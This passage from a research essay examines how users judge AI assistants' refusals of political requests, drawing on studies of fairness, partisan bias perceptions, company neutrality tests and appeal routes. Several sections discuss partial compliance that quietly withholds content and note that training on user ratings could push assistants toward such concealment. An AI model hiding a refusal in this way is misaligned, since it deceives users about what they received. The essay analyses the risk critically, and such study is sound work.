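Some measures come closer to capturing legitimacy than others. Ethical appropriateness and fairness are judgments about how a decision maker behaved, and both improved when people got a reason. Reasons did not affect Nahar and colleagues' overall rating, which included trustworthiness. But the Germans in Henning and Langenbach's experiment hardly distinguished between a fair outcome and fair treatment (the two ratings correlated at 0.88). So the experiments can show that a reason makes a refusal more tolerable,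 but concluding that it makes the refusal more legitimate requires a further inference.

People also gave their ratings moments after reading a response, when annoyance is probably strongest. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, asked 32 users of AI for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals to rate the effects of refusals in various scenarios. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), they rated the long-term effects 4.07 on average and the short-term effects 3.49.

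The sample was small, the subject was very different from politics, and people were estimating the long-term effects rather than reporting them. But a user could plausibly be annoyed by a refusal at first and see the sense in it a few days later. He could also become angrier if he heard from friends who had been refused too.

### Partial compliance and candor

Partial compliance was the most popular type of refusal in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. It is also the hardest to reconcile with fair procedure, because an assistant can't tell a user why it held something back without revealing that it did. People may have liked partial compliance because it hid the refusal from them.

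The transparency ratings support this. Participants gave partial compliance 4.41 and the explained refusal 4.25, although the chatbot said it was declining only in the explained refusal. They were rating how transparent the response *seemed* about what it disclosed, and they couldn't lower a rating because of a decision they hadn't noticed.

But participants could tell to some extent that partial compliance left something out. When they rated how far the chatbot had complied with the request, partial compliance scored 1.34 points lower than full compliance, and a direct refusal scored 4.18 points lower than full compliance. Partial compliance also gave them general information on their subject, which a direct refusal did not, and this must explain some of its popularity. So part of its advantage is a better outcome and part may be concealment, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

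To separate them, researchers could give people the same vague answer with and without a sentence admitting that it leaves out the specifics. The closest thing Zheng and colleagues tested is redirection, which openly declines and offers related material. It scored 1.33 points lower than partial compliance on satisfaction. The open refusal may have lowered satisfaction, or the redirections may have contained too little, since their model example only offers to suggest some general resources.

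Votes on Chatbot Arena hint that users mind a stated ethical concern much less than a refusal, as long as they still get some help. Pasch separately counted answers that raised an ethical concern but attempted the task anyway, such as a betting formula with a warning about gambling. These won 27% of the time against ordinary answers, compared with 4% for ethical refusals. Some of them may have withheld nothing, though, so they are an imperfect proxy for partial compliance that is open about what it withholds.

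Anthropic's constitution requires Claude to be open about declining but not to give its reasons. It therefore allows Claude to refuse without explanation, which people in these experiments liked least, but does not allow it to comply only partly without saying so, which they liked best.

OpenAI's earlier one-sentence limit on refusals also made them open, but it left almost no room for a reason specific to the user's case. Most of the style rules have since been removed from the Model Spec, so the wording of a refusal probably depends more on training than on a published instruction. A hidden refusal would still be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's stated wish that people understand how AI treats them.

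Training on users' ratings could still push an assistant toward concealment, because people in these experiments favored answers that seemed cooperative. This had not yet happened in 2025. Zheng and colleagues found that the nine models they tested seldom used partial compliance, and that the programs that score answers during training often ranked partial compliance below every other kind of refusal.

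An assistant could avoid both a vague leaflet and an empty refusal by writing Joel a page on what the ban would change and how its supporters defend it, and explaining that it left out the appeal for votes because it writes none for either side. That would give him useful material and a reason he could argue with. None of the five responses that Zheng and colleagues tested combined the two.

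## How partisan and religious groups judge the same response

A response that people like on average may still please one side and annoy the other. Researchers who study refusal wording have seldom compared political groups, so the best evidence comes from studies of how people judge answers to political questions or the removal of social media posts.

### Answers that both sides approve of

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define a neutral response by how people react to it. When a question divides people into two sides, the response should get as much approval as possible from both, and about the same amount from each.

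To apply this definition, the researchers give each response two scores from 0 to 1, one for the average approval on each side. They drop a response if another scores higher with one side and at least as high with the other. The remaining responses form what economists call a Pareto frontier, and the neutral response is the one whose two scores are closest together.

Suppose an assistant could respond to a question about abortion in three ways. An answer in favor of legal abortion scores 0.80 with Dana's side and 0.40 with Joel's, a balanced answer scores 0.65 with both, and a refusal scores 0.30 with both. The refusal is ruled out, even though its scores are equal, because both sides score the balanced answer higher. Of the two remaining answers, the balanced one is neutral because its scores are closer together. An assistant that refuses both Dana and Joel under the same rule is therefore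 procedurally neutral, but it is not neutral by this definition if both would have preferred some other response.

Stray and colleagues tested the definition on 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, and called the dataset PARETO. For each issue, they took ten questions ranging from neutral to heated, nearly all from Reddit posts. Five AI models answered each question in their usual way. GPT also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer that gave each side one short paragraph of equal length. Participants stated their position on four issues, read one answer on each without knowing which model had written it, and said how much they approved of it.

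| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

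The conservative side here means people who took the more conservative position on the issue in question, whatever they called themselves.

Both sides approved of the balanced answers almost equally, and each side liked them only slightly less than answers that argued its own case. Research on the news would suggest a worse result, because people with strong views tend to think even-handed coverage is biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. The two sides also gave Grok's usual answers nearly equal scores, but both liked the balanced answers more.

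Participants also rated how fair each answer was. On average, they rated an answer that argued only for their own side about as fair as a balanced one, which scored at most 2% lower. Similarly, in the Swedish experiments, people who got the outcome they wanted thought better of the procedure.

Abortion was one of the hardest issues. Conservatives' approval was 26% lower when the answer was balanced than when it argued their side, compared with less than 10% on average across all issues. Liberals' approval fell 14% in the same comparison on cutting police funding. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. A participant who opposed school vouchers complained that "there are not two sides of this coin." People with strong moral convictions might well react like this, though the researchers did not measure moral conviction. Even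 on abortion, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

Joel may react worse than these participants did if an assistant offers him a summary of the abortion debate instead of his leaflet. The participants judged answers to somebody else's question, and a balanced answer mostly meets the needs of someone who asks whether abortion should be legal. Joel wants to persuade his neighbors, so for him a balanced summary is a partial refusal. Answers to heated questions also received less approval than answers to neutral ones, and a request for campaign material is seldom neutral.

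Stray and colleagues did not test refusals, but some participants seem to have had them in mind. An automated analysis found that about 16% of the comments on the usual answers people liked praised the AI for taking on a controversial subject. The researchers also had trouble recruiting conservatives and raised the payment from $2.25 to $3.00 to get enough of them. Conservatives who deeply distrust AI may have stayed away, which would make the two sides appear to agree more than they do.

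### Slant that both parties notice

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked people which party an answer favored, rather than whether they approved of it. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, making 180,126 judgments without knowing which models had written the answers. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favored Democratic views.

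Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. Republicans saw it in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in those of seven. So many Democrats share Joel's general impression of these products, though he could be wrong about why the assistant declined his leaflet.

When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people saw less slant, especially if they were Republican, and were more likely to trust the answers. In the hiring experiment, by contrast, telling applicants that an algorithm was unbiased made its decision seem less fair. The applicants had only a statement to go on, whereas these participants could read the more neutral answers themselves. A company may gain more trust by changing what its assistant writes than by saying the assistant is unbiased.

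However, perceived slant is a poor guide to accuracy. Hall warns that people may not see a factually correct answer as neutral, and that some facts and principles should matter more than whether an answer seems neutral. If Joel's leaflet contained a false medical claim, an assistant that corrected it might seem to favor Dana.

The perception of bias had some basis in 2026. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a Washington Post test that used the questions from Westwood's study. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly every answer, while Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Joel could have heard about this without reading the Post, since the Houston radio station KTRH covered it in *AI Has An Opinion And It Usually Leans Left* (2026).

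Such reports may matter because people's expectations are easy to change. In the experiment in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party when neither group had read anything about it beforehand. Messages suggesting such a bias made people in both parties more likely to believe it, and the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant. Liberals as well as conservatives can therefore expect bias, and Dana could come to expect it too.

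### What a matched-pair test can show

Participants in these studies saw the whole answer they were judging. But a single refusal doesn't show how the assistant treats the other side, so researchers use matched-pair tests. The simplest of these compare how often an assistant refuses requests like Dana's and like Joel's. The refusal rates below are invented.

| Assistant | Refuses leaflets for legal abortion | Refuses leaflets for a ban | Gap |
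|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 2% | 3% | 1 point |
| One-sided | 5% | 45% | 40 points |
| Restrictive | 96% | 97% | 1 point |

The permissive and restrictive assistants do equally well if the test measures only the gap, even though the permissive one writes leaflets for nearly everybody and the restrictive one leaves nearly all of them disappointed. Dana and Joel might both dislike the restrictive assistant and each suspect that it helps the other.

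A reader can see that a balanced answer treats both sides alike, because each side gets a paragraph. An AI that refuses can only tell the reader that someone on the other side would get the same response. Refusing both sides would therefore probably win less approval than balanced answers did in the PARETO study, even if a matched-pair test showed that both approaches were perfectly symmetrical.

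Refusal rates also miss differences in quality. An assistant might write Dana a strong leaflet and Joel a weak one without refusing either. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to argue for and against positions on 14 topics in 16 languages. Only about 1% of the responses were refusals, but an AI judge found that 14.5% of the 12,318 pairs it graded helped one side more. The judge counted a pair as even-handed if the model helped both sides equally or declined both.

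The unequal pairs were concentrated on gender, immigration and climate change, and the imbalance ran in the same direction in all 11 models. The overall share of unequal pairs is less certain, because three AI judges from different developers rated between 85.9% and 97.2% of the pairs as even-handed. A company could therefore make its product look more even-handed by choosing a lenient judge.

Test accounts also differ from real ones because some assistants remember earlier conversations. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked ChatGPT about the midterm elections from their own accounts, with memory turned on and off. With memory on, the answers leaned toward each user's own party by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. ChatGPT almost never told anyone how to vote, and the difference seemed to lie in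 what it emphasized. The results are preliminary, but this kind of personalization could lead both Dana and Joel to see an assistant as fairer while it treats them less alike.

### What the companies measure

Anthropic and OpenAI publish tests of their models' political neutrality. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 matched pairs of requests on 150 topics, including some for persuasive essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the six models tested, graded whether the two responses in each pair were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused.

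Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5% of requests and Llama 4 refused 9%. An overall refusal rate of 5% could mean 5% on each side, or 10% on one side and none on the other. The even-handedness score should distinguish these cases, since it measures whether a model is equally helpful to both sides.

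But that depends on the grader. Anthropic found in a follow-up check that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed even when one response appeared helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Such a grader could miss a refusal hidden in a vague answer, just as Joel could. Human graders also agreed with each other less often (85%) than Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 (92%). Anthropic doesn't say whether the human graders' own politics explained their disagreements.

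A model can do well on this kind of test and still appeal more to one side. In the PARETO study by Stray and colleagues, a later Claude model's usual answers scored 0.64 with conservatives and 0.70 with liberals. The results are compatible because Anthropic tests whether Claude argues equally well for either side when asked, while PARETO tested what it writes when nobody tells it which side to take.

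Anthropic's training materials also suggest why an assistant might decline to write a leaflet but write the same case as an essay. Since early 2024, the company has trained models on statements of character. One begins "I do not generate rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views" and also rules out political ads and propaganda. Joel's leaflet falls between that statement and the company's wish that Claude make the best case for most viewpoints. Anthropic calls these statements experimental and revises them regularly.

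OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, from charged liberal to charged conservative. An AI grader checked responses for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving the model's own political opinions, covering one side more than another, and refusing political questions without good reason. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. Unjustified refusals were rare, and the models showed the most bias on charged questions, especially liberal ones.

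OpenAI counts a refusal as biased only if the Model Spec does not justify it. If the Model Spec contained a rule against campaign leaflets, a refusal that followed the rule would not count as biased, even if Joel's complaint was about the rule itself. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* does mention feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is weak evidence of how the assistant handles political requests. The people in the PARETO study and the Post's test looked only at political answers, and GPT's lean was easy to find in them.

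### Neutrality by executive order

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on July 23, defines neutrality for the AI models the US government buys. According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), a summary in a database of AI laws, the order tells agencies to buy language models that seek the truth and are ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's responses. National security systems can be exempt.

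The order does not cover the assistant that Joel uses at home. *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (Axios, 2025) reports that, under the order, the government should be hesitant to regulate how AI models work in the private market. But companies that want federal contracts have a reason to make their products look neutral. Stray and colleagues say that AI companies responded by tuning their models against various tests of neutrality. Fortune (2025) also placed Anthropic's publication of its test in the context of the administration's intensifying campaign against "woke AI."

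An order from one party's president is unlikely to settle what neutrality means for the other party. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies, a description that many Democrats would reject. Schaul reports that it led Democrats to fear that AI would start leaning to the right. If the assistant began to write leaflets like Joel's soon after the order, he might think the company was correcting its bias, while Dana might think it was giving in to political pressure. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall noted that the administration had not yet explained how to define or measure ideological bias. A matched-pair test would at least produce a number that both sides could debate.

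### Whether a refusal counts as censorship

Joel might object to any refusal, whichever side it affects. Research on social media suggests that Republicans and Democrats differ on this. In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) had 1,120 Democrats and Republicans each read two false headlines, one favorable to each party, and told them that fact-checkers had found both false.

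| Share of responses | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The company should remove the headline | 69% | 34% |
| Removing the headline is censorship | 29% | 65% |

The gap was about as large among people who agreed that the headline was false, so it wasn't mainly a dispute about facts. Republicans were equally reluctant to remove headlines that helped either party, which means they weren't protecting their own side. Democrats were somewhat less consistent, wanting to remove 75% of the headlines that helped Republicans and 64% of those that helped Democrats.

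If Joel shares the Republicans' attitude, hearing that the assistant also turned Dana down may not help, because he could see two acts of censorship instead of one. But declining to write a leaflet removes nothing he has already said, so people may object to it less than to removing a post. Appel and colleagues also suggest that party leaders may have shaped these preferences. Democrats in Congress have complained of censorship when schools ban textbooks, so the parties' positions could change with the subject.

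Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, found a similar gap but also more agreement. They asked 2,564 Americans what to do about imaginary posts that denied the Holocaust, climate change or the 2020 election result, or that spread falsehoods about vaccines. Most chose to remove the posts, with removal rates ranging from 58% for climate change denial to 71% for Holocaust denial. Democrats were much more willing to remove them than Republicans, who were split about evenly on most topics. Only for Holocaust denial did a majority in every group choose removal.

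People were no more likely to remove a post if its author belonged to the other party. The apparent conflict with the Democrats' behavior in the Appel study may arise because Appel and colleagues varied which party a claim helped, while Kozyreva and colleagues varied who posted it. People may treat opponents fairly as individuals and still be lenient toward claims that help their own side. If so, Dana could believe that she judges everyone by the same standard and still find Joel's leaflet more harmful than her own.

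Severe harm, such as deaths, made people in all three political groups more willing to remove a post. An assistant that can point to serious, concrete harm therefore has a reason that appeals to both parties, though it will seldom have one in a dispute about abortion. The participants also judged other people's posts, which is easier than accepting a decision about one's own request.

### Who should decide

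Partisans also disagree about who should make such decisions. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025), 3,000 Americans rated panels that could decide whether posts were harmfully misleading. The researchers asked them to imagine disagreeing with the panel's decision. Participants then answered five questions much like those in Pan and colleagues' Facebook study, including one about whether the panel should have the authority to decide. These questions make the experiment more relevant to legitimacy than studies of approval or slant, although participants never saw an actual decision.

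On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated experts in the subject of the post 4.17 and a computer algorithm about 2.97. They rated a coin flip and the head of the social media company about 2.8 each. When an assistant refuses Joel's leaflet, software applies a company's rule, so the refusal comes from the two kinds of decision maker that people rated little or no better than a coin flip. Members of both political parties gave the algorithm and the company head similarly low ratings.

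The parties differed mainly about experts, whom Republicans considered less legitimate than Democrats did. Republicans still preferred experts to a jury of three people with no particular qualifications. But when the jury was larger and its members had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning and could discuss the posts, Republicans rated it above the best expert panel. Democrats still preferred the experts, and independents rated the two about equally.

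Republicans had a higher opinion of ordinary jurors who had passed the test, so they did not object to knowledge as such. Martel and colleagues suspect Republicans objected to who the experts were. A company that wants Dana and Joel to accept its rule on leaflets might therefore do better with a large, well-informed citizens' jury than with a panel of professors. The researchers suggest such juries could help set the standards an algorithm applies. However, they ran the survey in 2023 and described the algorithm in a few words, and people may think differently of an assistant that can explain itself.

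### Religious users

The evidence on religious users is thin. The main results of the studies in this section compare people by party or by their position on an issue, not by religion. The PARETO analysis accounted for age, sex, ethnicity, employment and student status, but not religion. The finding that trust in the Supreme Court was higher among more religious Americans does not concern AI.

Party affiliation is a poor proxy for religion. A Catholic who follows church teaching opposes both abortion and the death penalty. Stray and colleagues classify the first position as conservative and the second as liberal. They also found that views on the death penalty had little to do with the usual left-right division, and that most participants held a mix of liberal and conservative positions. Grouping people by issue, as they did, is therefore more useful for studying religious users than grouping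 them by party, but it can't show whether religious and secular opponents of abortion react differently to the same response.

The companies' tests touch on religion only indirectly. OpenAI's questions cover gender roles and "family values." Anthropic, in one of its statements of character, asks Claude to respect "traditional values and institutions" alongside more progressive views. Neither company's account of its test gives a separate result for requests about faith.

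A test using paired religious requests would be harder to design than a political one. Researchers could ask for letters inviting a neighbor to church and to a mosque, or for sermons for and against the ordination of women. But religions don't divide into two opposing sides, and comparing ten faiths takes 45 pairs for every kind of request, before adding atheists or the divisions within each faith. Requests that look alike can also differ in meaning, since a joke about a prophet may offend followers of one religion far more than a similar joke would offend followers of another.

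Religious users may also react differently to the reason given for a refusal. If the assistant tells Joel that his leaflet would be wrong, it makes a moral judgment on a subject where he may look to scripture or his church. He might find this more presumptuous than a reference to company policy, but researchers would need to test that.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied the style of an assistant's refusal and reported how people of different parties or religions reacted. Nahar and colleagues came close, but they compared people by how much they disliked uncertainty, not by party or religion. We can therefore only infer from studies of other decisions whether a considerate refusal works equally well for Dana and Joel.

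In the experiment, participants would first report their party, religion and position on abortion, how strongly they hold that position as a moral conviction, and whether they expect AI companies to be biased. They would then ask an assistant for a leaflet supporting their own side. Each would randomly receive one of four responses: the leaflet, a bare refusal, a refusal with a reason, or a refusal with a reason and proof that the assistant had also turned down the other side. Afterwards they would say whether the assistant had treated them fairly and whether the company was entitled to make the rule.

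The main obstacle is sample size. Detecting a difference between two equally large groups in how much a reason helps requires about four times as many people as detecting an average benefit of the same size. Separating religious from secular people within each party would require still more. The PARETO study had more than 7,000 participants, so an experiment on this scale is feasible.

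## Whether appeal routes help

In that experiment, a refusal would be final, but Joel can argue with a real assistant. He may care more about changing its answer than about how the refusal is worded, and he has four ways to try to change it.

| Route | Who decides | What can change | Does the user hear back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining his purpose in the conversation | The assistant | The response to this request | At once |
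| Asking the assistant to reconsider | The same assistant | The response to this request | At once |
| Reporting a wrong refusal to the company | Company staff, if they act on it | The rules, or later versions of the assistant | Usually not |
| Appealing a suspended account | The company's safety staff | Access to the account | Usually, but perhaps without reasons |

If Joel explains that his church will print the leaflet under its own name, he gives the assistant a new fact to consider. But if he only says the refusal was wrong, he is asking it to review its own decision, which courts normally leave to a different judge.

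### What ChatGPT and Claude offer

Users of ChatGPT and Claude can explain themselves or object by typing another message. They can also press a thumbs-down button and add a comment, but this sends feedback to the company and isn't a request for a decision.

The companies' formal appeals cover enforcement actions rather than refusals. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the actions the company may take, such as warnings, account restrictions and limits on sharing content, and does not include refusals. Users can appeal by email or through customer support, and OpenAI reverses the action if the appeal succeeds. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* offers a form to people who think the company wrongly suspended their account, and says the company will reply.

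Neither company appears to have a procedure for staff to review an individual refusal and tell the user their decision. An assistant that told Joel to "ask the company to review the decision", like the one in the opening example, would be promising a review that apparently doesn't exist.

Even when a company has a formal appeal route, users may hear little back. OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* page says the company aims to review reports, appeals and complaints within 10 business days, but follows up only if it needs more information or has some to share. A user who hears nothing can't tell whether staff rejected his complaint or never read it. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test of OpenAI's reporting system by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Those reports concerned harmful content, so complaints about refusals might fare differently.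 In *Account Deactivated*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that the company upheld a "warning" when it had shut down his whole account, and then closed the case to further appeals. This is one person's story, but it shows how a careless reply can make an appeal do more harm than good.

Small changes to a reporting form can make people feel more heard. In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, Shim and Jhaver (2024) had 2,936 Americans report an inappropriate post using one of 54 versions of a form. People felt they had more voice when the form included a text box for their objections. They also wanted to learn the result and to know whether the reviewers were politically neutral. People who report an AI refusal would probably want to know both.

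### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives people a legal right to challenge some decisions by online services. According to the European Commission, the right covers platforms' decisions that affect, suspend, delete or "shadow ban" users' content or accounts. An assistant that declines to write a leaflet does not remove the user's posts or take any action on their account.

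Article 20 of the DSA places the main duty to handle users' complaints on online platforms, which store users' content and spread it to the public. The European Commission announced on August 31, 2026, in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, that ChatGPT counts as a very large online search engine. OpenAI must therefore assess and reduce risks, including those to elections and fundamental rights, by January 2027. This does not give users a right to complain about a particular answer. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, add that the Commission has not designated the chat function separately, though it may do so later.

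OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* nevertheless covers ChatGPT and says users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, without specifying which. These probably include account suspensions but not refusals. A lawyer could argue that Joel's request is content he supplied and that the refusal restricts it, but this would stretch a rule written for things people post.

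The DSA may help users more as a group than individually. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that vetted researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study risks to elections. If these requests can cover the chat function, researchers could check whether ChatGPT refuses to help with one side's campaign material more often than the other's.

For platforms, the DSA also provides outside bodies that settle disputes. RTÉ's *Nudity, bullying and hate speech among complaints to social media appeals body* reported in October 2025 that one of them, the Appeals Centre Europe, had ruled against the platform in more than three-quarters of its decisions. The Centre covered six social media services and no chatbots. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) says that when a case concerns a suspended account, platforms almost always fail to supply the content it needs to review the decision. A similar body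 for AI refusals would have less trouble getting the content, because Joel could send it the conversation himself. But it would still need the AI company's help to find out what happened to people like Dana.

### A hearing before an AI judge

Joel can best influence the assistant before it decides. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested whether people value a hearing when the judge is a machine. In their first experiment, 1,710 Americans read about John, who either lost a dispute over a damaged camera, was denied bail, or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could trace how the decision was made. The second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail case.

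The table shows how each change affected ratings of the procedure's fairness, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Change | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A hearing instead of none | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Traceable reasoning instead of untraceable | +0.31 | +0.30 |
| An algorithm instead of a human | -0.47 | -0.58 |

A hearing made both human and algorithmic judges seem fairer, and even the larger experiment detected no difference in how much it helped each. This is striking because John presented his case to a computer that transcribed his speech, and he lost in every version. An algorithm that offered a hearing and traceable reasoning seemed about as fair as a human who offered neither.

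Chen and colleagues also explored why people preferred human judges. Doubts about the algorithm's accuracy and thoroughness seemed to matter more than the feeling that it couldn't understand John or give him a voice. If the same is true of assistants, Joel will be more impressed by an assistant that deals with the facts he has given it than by one that expresses sympathy. However, participants were judging John's treatment and had no stake in the result. Fulay and colleagues' AI interviewer had no clear effect on whether people accepted a vote they had lost themselves.

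### A right to appeal afterwards

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023), 267 people read about Kim, whose loan application a bank's algorithm had rejected. Some read that Kim could contest the decision or the decision maker. The researchers separately varied whether a human oversaw the original decision, whether the bank explained it, and whether the loan was for a holiday or a home.

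The right to contest made the procedure seem fairer, but the analysis found moderate evidence that human oversight has no such effect. Martin and Waldman's surveys had similar results for both safeguards. This suggests that an AI company would achieve more by giving Joel a way to challenge the assistant than by telling him that staff supervise it.

People still thought Kim had little say. On a scale from -3 to 3, they rated her voice in the process at -1.84 if she couldn't contest anything, -0.81 if she could contest the decision, and -0.65 if she could contest the decision maker. They also rated her influence over the outcome well below zero in all three cases. The right to contest mostly convinced them that the bank could correct a mistake. Kim's story ended before any appeal, so they never learned whether the bank would listen.

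Evidence from social media is less encouraging. Yurrita and colleagues cite an experiment by Kristen Vaccaro and two colleagues in which no form of appeal made contested moderation decisions seem fairer. Participants wrote their own appeals, which takes effort that a reader of Kim's story doesn't have to make. Many used their appeals to object to the purpose of moderation, the use of automation, or inconsistency across the whole system. A reviewer who only checks whether the company applied its rule correctly can't answer these objections, and Joel's would probably be similar.

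### Influence over what happens next

An authority that won't reverse a decision can also give people a say in what happens next. *It's Not Over When It's Over* (de Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson, 2022) lists four things an authority can do after an unpopular decision: announce it well, explain it, let people speak about it, and reduce the harm it causes.

The researchers' Swedish summary, *Det är inte över förrän det är över* (2023), describes two experiments that tested this idea using the closure of an imaginary Swedish school. In one, 2,911 people read about the closure as members of the public. In the other, 3,704 imagined that their own children went to the school. Participants gave their immediate reaction to the decision, then read how the authority had announced and explained it, and whether those affected could influence how it was carried out, for example by helping to organize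 school buses.

The support was clearest among the imagined parents. They were more accepting when the authority told them about the closure directly, explained what it would achieve and let them help shape what came next. These steps helped whether or not the authority had consulted parents beforehand. This is encouraging for AI companies, because an assistant often refuses before it has asked anything. The result also extends the 1990 finding that students valued a chance to speak even after an experimenter had set their goal.

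Joel could have a say in what he gets instead of the leaflet, which would be his equivalent of the school buses. The assistant could ask whether he would prefer a page on what the ban would change, comments on his own draft, or the addresses of groups that print such leaflets. That would let him influence something even if the refusal stood. But he can write his own leaflet more easily than a parent can open a school, so he may leave. de Fine Licht and colleagues also warn that real decisions differ from written stories about them.

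### The frustration effect

Giving people a voice can backfire. In the late 1970s, the psychologist Robert Folger and his colleagues found that people who could give their opinion sometimes reacted worse to an unfair outcome than people who could not. This "frustration effect" is less common than the usual benefit of voice, and more likely when people learn that others also think the outcome unfair. An invitation to speak raises people's hopes, and if nothing comes of it, they may decide the invitation was a pretense.

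This could explain why TikTok users who disagreed with an algorithm's decision thought less of it when they could contest it, though that experiment did not test the explanation. Joel is at particular risk if he argues with the assistant every week and then hears at church that nobody else has ever gotten it to change a decision either.

Suppose one appeal route succeeds 2% of the time and another 30%. A user doesn't see these rates, only their own results and perhaps their friends'. If each appeal is independent, a user who appeals ten times has an 82% chance of losing every time at the 2% rate and a 3% chance at the 30% rate. To have a better than even chance of winning at least once, they need 35 appeals at 2% but only two at 30%.

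Whether a route is worth offering also depends on how people react when they lose. If *p* is the chance of success, *G* the acceptance a successful appeal gains and *L* the acceptance a failed one loses, the average change is

*p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L*.

In the earlier invented example, Joel's acceptance was 20 after an abrupt refusal and 65 if he got the leaflet, so *G* is 45. If 2% of appeals succeed, the route lowers average acceptance when *L*, the drop in acceptance after a failed appeal, is more than about 0.9 points. If 30% succeed, *L* can be up to 19 points before average acceptance falls. If people value being heard even when they lose, *L* is negative and both routes raise average acceptance. Nobody seems to have measured *L* for an assistant's refusals, let alone after a tenth attempt.

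Real success rates vary about as widely as those in the example. Anthropic's figures, from Anthropic (2025), Anthropic and Anthropic (2026), concern banned accounts.

| Decisions under appeal | Appeals | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's account bans, January to June 2025 | 35,000 | 2.9% |
| Anthropic's account bans, July to December 2025 | 52,000 | 3.3% |
| Anthropic's account bans, January to June 2026 | 398,000 | 10.6% |
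| Platforms' moderation decisions under the DSA | 165 million | 30% |

In *DSA appeals*, Maynard calculates an even higher rate for platforms in the second half of 2025, at 39.1% of complaints with a known outcome.

A high success rate for appeals may mean that reviewers listen or that the original decisions were careless, so it is not necessarily good news. Reviewers may reject most appeals because nearly all the original decisions were correct, or because they uphold whatever decision comes before them. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, so the rise in successful appeals could reflect more mistakes, more generous reviewers or both.

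An appeals process also corrects mistakes only for people who appeal. In both of those periods, Anthropic received about one appeal for every 20 to 30 bans. People who expect bias may see no point in appealing, and their group would then get fewer mistakes corrected even if the reviewers were neutral.

### Yielding to reasons without rewarding persistence

If failed appeals frustrate people, a company might want its assistant to give in more often. But that would favor users who keep arguing over users who accept a refusal. Suppose an assistant has a 20% chance of giving in each time a user objects to its refusal to write a leaflet, whatever the objection. A user who objects once has a 20% chance of getting the leaflet, and one who objects five times has a 67% chance. If Dana gives up after one objection and Joel doesn't, Joel is more likely to get his leaflet because he kept objecting, regardless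 of what either leaflet says.

People with moral convictions about abortion may be the most persistent, so an assistant like this would reward the most committed campaigners on both sides. It would also favor people who argue well or are willing to lie.

An assistant that never changes its answer treats everyone alike but makes the hearing pointless, and Joel will probably notice.

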